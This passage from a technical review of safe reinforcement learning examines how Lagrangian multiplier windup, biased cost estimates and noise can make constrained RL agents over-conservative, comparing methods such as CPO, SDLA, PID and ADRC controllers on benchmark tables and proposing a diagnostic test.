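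In safe RL, a designer could reset the multiplier only after the cost has stayed below the limit by some margin for several iterations. Resetting it to an estimate of λ* instead of zero would also help, as Shinskey's preset did for the cold reactor. Ding and Lavaei's restarts instead periodically return the policy to random actions and discard old data, because the environment may have changed, but they keep the multiplier.

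### Computing λ afresh at each iteration

If stored violations cause the trouble, an algorithm can avoid storing them. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does this by resetting its dual variables in every iteration, according to Yang and colleagues. Each time, it searches for the best policy that is close to the current one and whose predicted cost meets the limit. The multiplier weights cost against reward only within that local problem, so violations from a thousand iterations ago have no effect on it.

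However, a method that doesn't remember past violations can't correct a repeated error. Suppose each policy step raises the cost by 3 more than CPO predicts. At a cost of 28, CPO plans a step down to the limit of 25, but the cost stays at 28, and the same happens in the next iteration. An integral would add up the excess of 3 until the penalty was large enough to remove it. Such errors could explain why CPO exceeded the limit in both of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, as it had in the original Safety Gym benchmark.

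#### From a switch to a smooth response

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the best-response argument behind dual restarts. With the policy fixed and λ capped, the exact best response jumps from zero to λ_max as the cost crosses the limit. Adding a quadratic penalty λ²/(2β) smooths the jump into

λ = min(λ_max, β · max(0, J_C − d)).

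This penalty is purely proportional, so it leaves a lasting violation of λ/β. It also starts only after the agent has broken the limit, and later still if the cost estimate is delayed.

Their method, SDLA, therefore adds a second cost signal. Let m be the average cost of the episodes in the batch, with more weight on episodes that have a high return after the penalty. Between zero and the cap, the new multiplier satisfies

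λ = β (J_C + m − d).

The program finds it with 15 steps of a simple search and needs no step size for the multiplier. Because m is added to the cost, the penalty can start while the agent is still within the limit.

That early start can make the agent too cautious if β is too large. Suppose all episodes in the toy problem have the same cost, so that m = J_C. The penalty then begins at a cost of 12.5, half the limit. The resting point depends on β:

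| β | Cost at rest (limit 25) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 81.7 | 90 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 14.2 | 38 |

Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable β gives the optimal policy under their conditions, but its formula, λ*/m, requires evaluating m at the optimum. For other choices of β, they show that if the cap is high enough, the remaining violation is at most the slack bound on λ* divided by β. This bound has the same form as the residual of an averaged integral.

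A large β tightens that bound but makes convergence harder. Their convergence theorem requires that the policy and the multiplier do not react too strongly to each other. In the toy problem with β = 0.04, if the policy adapts fully to each new λ, a small error in λ becomes four times as large and changes sign with each update. Training would converge only if the policy changed gradually.

On HASARD, a set of safety tasks that the agent sees as first-person images, a PPO version of SDLA earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the cost limits. This shows that a multiplier without a stored sum can work with large networks, but not how much return the agent would have lost to windup with an ordinary integral.

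#### A penalty that starts before the limit

The method of Yang and colleagues also makes the weight depend only on the present cost, but leaves the agent on the safe side. Its penalty is a barrier that steepens near the limit. The resulting weight on cost is

1/(τ (d − J_C))

as long as the cost is at least 1/τ² below the limit, and τ from there on. If τ is large enough, the agent comes to rest 1/(τλ) below the limit. In the toy problem with τ = 2, the cost settles at 24.5 and the return at 49.5, so the agent gives up only 1% of the achievable return.

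However, the weight is very sensitive to the cost. It rises from 0.5 to 2 as the cost goes from 24 to 24.75, and noise in the cost estimate could easily be that large. The constant τ also caps the weight, so if τ is lower than λ*, the agent will exceed the limit permanently.

### Tightening the limit gradually

The last approach keeps the ordinary sum of violations but makes the early ones smaller. It starts training with a loose limit and tightens it step by step, as an operator ramps a setpoint to keep a valve from saturating.

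*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) combines such a schedule with dual restarts. The paper trains a model to explain its data with a limited number of causal links. The limit starts at the largest possible number and falls linearly to its final value over the first 150,000 of 300,000 iterations. This keeps the model from dropping links before its other parameters have had time to adjust.

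The toy problem shows how the schedule could help a slow learner. If the limit falls linearly from 100 to 25 over 200 iterations, the cost still stays at 100 for the first 100, but the first violations are tiny, and λ reaches only 19 instead of 75. λ also falls faster afterwards, because the limit is still 62.5 when the policy responds, and a looser limit allows larger negative errors. It drops to 1.1 in about 33 iterations instead of 302.

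During the rest of the schedule, the agent is allowed to exceed the final limit. Its cost follows the moving limit from about 50 down to 25 over nearly 70 iterations, whereas with a fixed limit it would have been far below 25. This extra cost hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real robot it means more harm.

The schedule also has to last longer than the agent takes to learn safe behaviour. If the slow learner needed 300 iterations to respond, the same 200-iteration schedule would lower the peak of λ only from 225 to 150.

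## Telling windup apart from other causes of low return

Caps, gates, averages and resets act on the stored sum of past violations or on the weight computed from it, so they can't help an agent whose return is low for some other reason. At the end of training, an agent held back by windup can look much like one with an inaccurate cost estimate or a very strict limit. Published comparisons don't directly show how often windup causes low return, because most of them report return and cost without λ. The largest one suggests that, with common settings, a learned multiplier is seldom still far too high when training ends.

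### Eight tasks, two limits, three ways to set the weight

Spoor and colleagues made 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. In 2,000 of them, they trained ten agents at each of the 25 fixed weights on each of the eight tasks, which gave the return-cost curves described earlier. Each curve is an approximate frontier, the best return PPO reached at each cost. For each of two cost limits, they then used the smoothed results to pick the fixed weight that should just meet the limit, and trained ten more agents at that weight.

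They compared these agents with agents trained under the basic dual update and under a proportional-integral (PI) rule with both gains at 0.0001. The table gives return / cost, averaged over ten runs and over the last 5% of training:

| Task | Limit | Fixed weight chosen | Fixed weight | Dual update | PI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
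| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
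| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
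| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

All the runs rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so these weights are not in units of return per unit of cost.

Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the dual update had the highest return in seven settings, the PI rule in six and the fixed weight in two. On the goal task at a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than the spread between runs.

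Under the dual update, the average cost was between 78% and 111% of the limit in all 16 settings. If λ had still been far too high at the end, the cost should have been much lower. The fixed weights, which cannot wind up, left the cost below 40% of the limit in six settings.

A low cost did not always come with a low return. On the circle task at a limit of 25, the fixed-weight agents had a cost of only 4.75, but their return was just 0.9 lower than that of the PI agents, whose cost was almost five times as high. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gaps between fixed-weight results and the frontier to smoothing in their estimates. On the Ant task at the same limit, the fixed-weight agents did much worse, with an average return of −2,602 and a standard deviation of 6,697. Some of those runs must have failed badly even though their weight never changed.

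An average over ten runs can hide one over-conservative agent. On the circle task at a limit of 25, the dual update's return had a standard deviation of 10.3, compared with 1.0 for the PI rule. Nine runs with a return near 45 and one near 12 would produce almost exactly the reported average and standard deviation. Either windup or an unlucky start could explain such a low run.

### What the last 5% of training leaves out

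The last 5% of these runs covers only about 88 of their 1,750 multiplier updates, so the averages don't directly show whether a multiplier wound up early and recovered by the 1,600th update.

In the toy problem with a slow learner, an early violation lasting 100 updates is followed by a recovery of about 300, during which the return averages about 3.4 out of a possible 50. The recovery takes up 17% of a 1,750-update run but doesn't show up in the averages over the last 88 updates, which are a cost of 25 and a return of 50. If the early violation lasts 500 updates, λ reaches 375 and is still at about 62 when the run ends. The final averages are then a return of about 0.7 and almost no cost, which isn't enough to identify windup as the cause.

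Final averages can hide temporary windup completely, and readers cannot identify lasting windup from them without a record of λ. Spoor and colleagues plot λ, return and cost over the whole of training, but they average the curves over ten runs, which flattens any peaks in λ that come at different times in different runs.

### A limit that is expensive to meet

On the goal task with a cost limit of 10, the strict limit explains the dual-update agents' low return better than windup does. Their return was 6.6, compared with 22.3 for the PI agents, but the PI agents had 2.7 times the allowed cost. The fixed-weight agents, which did meet the limit, had a return of only 5.8.

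The PI rule probably failed here because it accumulated violations too slowly. If λ starts at 1, an integral gain of 0.0001 requires an average violation of about 21 over the 1,750 updates to raise λ to the fixed weight of 4.67. This slow growth is the opposite of windup, and it made the agents look more capable than they were. Spoor and colleagues tested only this one pair of gains, so the results are weak evidence about PI control in general.

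Loosening the limit is a useful check because a looser limit permits every policy that the stricter one permits, so the best achievable return cannot fall. Under the dual update, however, the Ant robot's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 when the limit rose from 25 to 400. The Hopper's return stayed at 1,683 while its cost rose from 24.5 to 358. The agents trained at 400 evidently failed to find better policies that their limit allowed. A high final λ probably wasn't the reason, because their average costs were 81% (Ant) and 89% (Hopper) of the limit, but these averages cannot rule out damage from a high λ earlier in training.

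Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat parts of its frontier. They suggest limits of 15 and 40 for the goal task and 50 and 150 for the button task. A steep frontier means that the limit is restrictive, not that the task is hard to learn.

The frontier also depends on the training algorithm. In a preliminary test on the circle task, with 15 fixed weights and five runs per weight, SAC's frontier had a less favourable tradeoff than PPO's. A SAC agent that falls short of PPO's frontier may therefore be doing as well as SAC can.

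### Biased cost estimates

PPO-Lagrangian measures cost on fresh episodes from the current policy. Off-policy methods such as SAC also learn from data that older policies collected, and many of them update λ using a neural network's prediction of the cost. If the prediction is wrong, training settles at the wrong cost.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why cost predictions have to be more accurate than reward predictions. Ranking actions correctly by reward can be enough to improve a policy, even if every predicted value is too high. But the dual update compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit, so a small error in that prediction can move λ in the wrong direction.

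Suppose the cost prediction in the toy problem is always 9 too high. Training settles where the predicted cost is 25 and the true cost is 16. λ stays at 1.25 and the return at 40, when 50 was possible. As with windup, the true cost is below the limit and λ is above its optimal value. But here λ is steady, so more training won't bring it down.

Without a correction, the cost network usually underestimates cost rather than overestimating it. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the network underestimates. Training the network on its own predictions also spreads the error to other states. Wu and colleagues checked this on a Lagrangian version of SAC by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing the measured cost with the prediction. The network severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often broke the limit.

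Wu and colleagues' correction can produce overly conservative policies. It trains several cost networks on the same data and replaces the cost prediction with the average of the networks' predictions plus k standard deviations. With k = 2, this gave an approximate upper bound on the true cost in two example tasks. They acknowledge that such a bound can reduce reward because it rules out some policies that meet the cost limit.

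CAL therefore adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, calculated from the cautious cost estimate. The penalty is meant to steady the policy, so that the networks see more data from similar policies, disagree less and need a smaller safety margin. It is also meant to reduce the unnecessary caution that windup causes, by lowering the effective weight when the agent is safe but λ is still high. It can lower the weight by at most the penalty factor ρ times d. In the toy problem with ρ = 1, it reduces a weight of 75 to about 50 and raises the return from 0.7 to 1. CAL oscillated less than the upper bound alone, but this comparison did not separate the effects of bias, oscillation and windup.

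Underestimated costs were still a central problem in March 2026. To counter them, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses several networks to predict quantiles of the future cost, pools the quantiles, discards the lowest and averages the rest. If six of eight quantiles are 0 and two are 40, the average is 10, and discarding two zeros raises it to 13.3. The number discarded controls the bias, so discarding too many would make the agent permanently too cautious.

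Their agent also collects data with a more exploratory policy than the one it is training, so the cost logged during data collection can differ from the cost of the policy that the designer later tests.

### Noise at the zero cut-off

Noise can keep λ above its optimal value even if the cost estimate is correct on average. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an agent that ignores cost has an average cost of 24. The optimal multiplier is then zero. But if each batch estimate has a standard error of 5, many estimates will exceed 25 and raise λ. Estimates below 25 lower it, but λ cannot go below zero, so its average is positive.

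If the policy does not react and the errors are independent, a standard result from queueing theory limits this average to

η σ² / (2m),

where σ is the standard error and m is the margin between the true cost and the limit. The average is close to this bound when m is small compared with σ. For the agent above, it is at most 0.125 with a step size of 0.01 and 1.25 with a step size of 0.1. A margin of 10 would make both values ten times smaller. A real policy does react, which lowers its cost, widens the margin and reduces λ.

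The cut-off can also make an agent too cautious when λ* is positive, if λ swings widely enough to reach zero. This can happen without a large early violation. Each time the cut-off applies, it leaves λ higher than the plain update would. If λ has no trend over a long run, costs below the limit must offset these additions, so the average cost is below the limit by the average addition per update divided by η.

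PID rules also cut off the derivative term at zero, so it responds only to rising costs. If two successive estimates have independent errors with standard error σ, the positive part of their difference averages 0.56σ even when the true cost is constant. With σ = 5 and a derivative gain of 1, noise alone would add an average of 2.8 to λ. Implementations usually smooth the measurements first, which reduces the effect.

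Experimental evidence for this cause is thin. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* includes a noise test on a swimming robot. The method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unexplained changes in the cost and corrects for them. These are the results for the trained policies:

| Noise level | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 39.6 |
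| 2 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 20.5 |

At a noise level of 5, cost and reward both fell sharply, as they would if noise had raised λ. But noise levels of 2 and 10 halved the reward with almost no change in cost, which a higher λ does not explain. The paper does not report λ or where the noise enters, so the noise may have just made the task harder to learn.

### What newer controllers measured

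Several newer methods aim to make the penalty respond faster, and overshoot in λ is part of their motivation.

#### Augmented PPO

Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), added a quadratic penalty to PPO-Lagrangian a year before CAL did the same for SAC. On a task where the Ant robot runs under a speed limit, they observed that the multiplier of the ordinary Lagrangian method lagged well behind the cost. It was often too small to control the cost, or so large that it restricted the cost more than necessary.

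The averages on that task fit this description. With a limit of 103.1, the ordinary method had a cost of 80.9 and a return of 998, while augmented PPO had a cost of 102.2 and a return of 1,063. The ordinary method left about a fifth of the cost limit unused, and its return was 6% lower. On a goal task, its return was 31% lower (16.2 against 23.6), but the costs were close (22.2 and 24.3). If an extra unit of cost is worth about one unit of return, as in the goal task of Spoor and colleagues, the difference in cost explains only about 2 of the 7.4 units, and most of the gain must have come from better or steadier learning.

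Dai and colleagues also looked at a method that caps its multiplier. They found that the cap stopped the oscillation in the Ant task but judged that it made the cost limit harder to satisfy. However, the method's average cost of 100.0 was within the limit.

The paper's algorithm uses the penalty factor ρ as the multiplier's step size and increases it whenever the gap between cost and limit is large. Increasing ρ can shorten unwinding because later updates are larger than earlier ones. If ρ starts at 0.02 in the toy problem and grows by 1% per update, the early violation raises λ to about 256, compared with 150 at a constant ρ. But λ then needs only about 107 safe updates to come down, compared with about 300. The paper has no experiment that tests this effect.

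#### Predictive Lagrangian optimization

*Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that has no running sum. At each iteration, the method predicts the cost over the next 20 policy updates under different sequences of multipliers. It chooses the sequence that minimizes the sum of squared costs plus a small penalty on λ², and applies only the first multiplier in that sequence.

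Without a stored sum, past violations cannot keep λ high. In the toy problem, the method would set λ to zero for most of the early violation, because no multiplier could change the cost within the next 20 updates. A real policy might need a sustained penalty for more than 20 updates before it learned to be safe, so a short horizon also has risks.

The experiments covered two small control tasks, a double integrator and a pole balanced on a cart. The cost could not be negative and its limit was zero, so the integral in the PID baseline could never fall. These conditions favoured finding over-conservatism in the baseline, but the two methods had comparable average rewards. The predictive method was safer, and on the double integrator it kept the system within the safety tolerance from a set of starting states up to 7.2% larger than the baseline did. If an excessive multiplier had been the baseline's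 main problem, its reward should have suffered more than its safety.

#### ADRC

ADRC initially compares the cost with a moving target. The target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit at a rate c_r. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target after t updates is

d + (J_C(0) − d)(1 + c_r t) e^(−c_r t).

This works like a gradually tightening limit, and it removes roughly the first 2/c_r updates of violation from the integral. In the toy problem with c_r = 0.1, the integral's contribution to λ is 60 instead of 75 after 100 unsafe updates, and about 4 instead of 15 after 20. The moving target protects well against windup only if the agent learns to be safe while the target is still falling.

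The experiments in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* mainly measured violations during training, which ADRC usually reduced. Its effect on return is less clear. For the Hopper robot with a cost limit of 25, the paper reports both averages over training and test results for the final policies.

| Method | Return / cost during training | Return / cost of final policy |
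|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 1,366 / 23.9 | 1,466 / 48.2 |
| PPO with ADRC | 1,156 / 17.4 | 1,520 / 8.2 |
| TRPO with PID | 1,448 / 24.4 | 1,038 / 18.7 |
| TRPO with ADRC | 1,081 / 12.0 | 1,384 / 12.9 |

During training, ADRC looks over-conservative, with a return 15% to 25% lower and a cost well below the limit. But the final ADRC policies had a higher return at a lower cost, which suggests otherwise. On the Ant robot's circle task, PPO with ADRC averaged a cost of 3.2 during training, at the same limit of 25. The paper presents this low cost as an advantage, but that depends on how much return the agent gave up, which the corresponding results table doesn't show.

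ADRC sets one of its gains from the largest ratio observed so far between changes in the cost's acceleration and changes in the cost or its rate of change. A single noisy measurement can make this ratio very large, and because the formula uses the maximum, the gain can stay high afterwards.

In the ablations, removing either the moving target or the adaptive gain made violations more frequent with PPO on a task where a race car drives to goals. Two of the paper's tables label these results in opposite ways, so it is unclear which component mattered more. The ablation tables report neither return nor λ.

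None of the experiments on these methods isolates windup. They change several parts of the update at once, and none deliberately creates a long early violation and then tracks the integral as the agent recovers. The gating ablation by Peng and colleagues comes closest to a direct test.

### A test for a single timid agent

A designer can usually learn more about an over-conservative agent from its own logs than from benchmark averages. The following test lowers λ, which may cause constraint violations, so it needs a simulator.

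1. At every multiplier update, log λ, the integral state before any clipping, the cost estimate used in the update, and the return. At intervals, measure the true cost of the current policy on fresh episodes.
2. Train agents at several fixed weights with the same algorithm, gradient scaling and number of steps. Use several runs per weight, since a single run can fail by chance. These runs give an estimate of λ* and of the return possible at the limit.
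3. Save the timid agent and continue training from two copies. Leave one unchanged. In the other, lower λ to the estimate of λ*, hold it there until the policy has adapted, and then let the usual update take over again.

In the second copy, the designer must also lower the integral state and clear any running averages in the multiplier's optimizer. Otherwise, the next update may restore the old λ.

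The toy problem shows why the last part of step 3 matters. Two hundred updates after the slow learner first responds, λ is 25 and the return is 2. Lowering λ to 1 raises the return to 50 at a cost of 25, and λ stays there when the usual update resumes. If the cause is instead a cost estimate that is 9 too high, λ is 1.25 and the return is 40. Lowering λ to 1 also raises the return to 50 at a true cost of 25, but the estimated cost is 34, so the update pushes λ back to 1.25.

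| Logs before the restart | After lowering λ | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| True cost well below the limit, λ high and falling | Return rises, cost stays within the limit, λ stays low | Windup |
| λ at a bound, integral state far beyond it | Return rises once the integral state is lowered too | Strict windup |
| True cost near the limit, λ steady, return close to that of fixed-weight agents | Return rises, but cost exceeds the limit | Restrictive limit |
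| Estimated cost near the limit, true cost well below it | Return rises, then λ climbs back | Overestimated cost |
| λ fluctuates and often touches zero | Return rises, then λ returns to its old average | Noise at the cut-off |
| True cost and return both low | Both stay low | Lost exploration or another learning failure |

Increasing the batch size is another way to check for noise. Quadrupling the number of episodes per batch halves the standard error, so for a policy that barely reacts to λ, the bound on the average λ falls to a quarter. Larger batches do not remove a consistent bias in the cost estimate.

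Windup may have been the original cause even if lowering λ changes nothing, because a high λ can stop an agent from exploring, and the agent may then stay inactive after λ falls. To check, the designer can train new agents from the same random starts, with and without a cap on λ somewhat above the estimate of λ*. If the capped agents learn the task and the uncapped ones repeatedly stop acting after a peak in λ, the peak probably caused the failure. If both groups fail, the task or the learning algorithm is the more likely cause.
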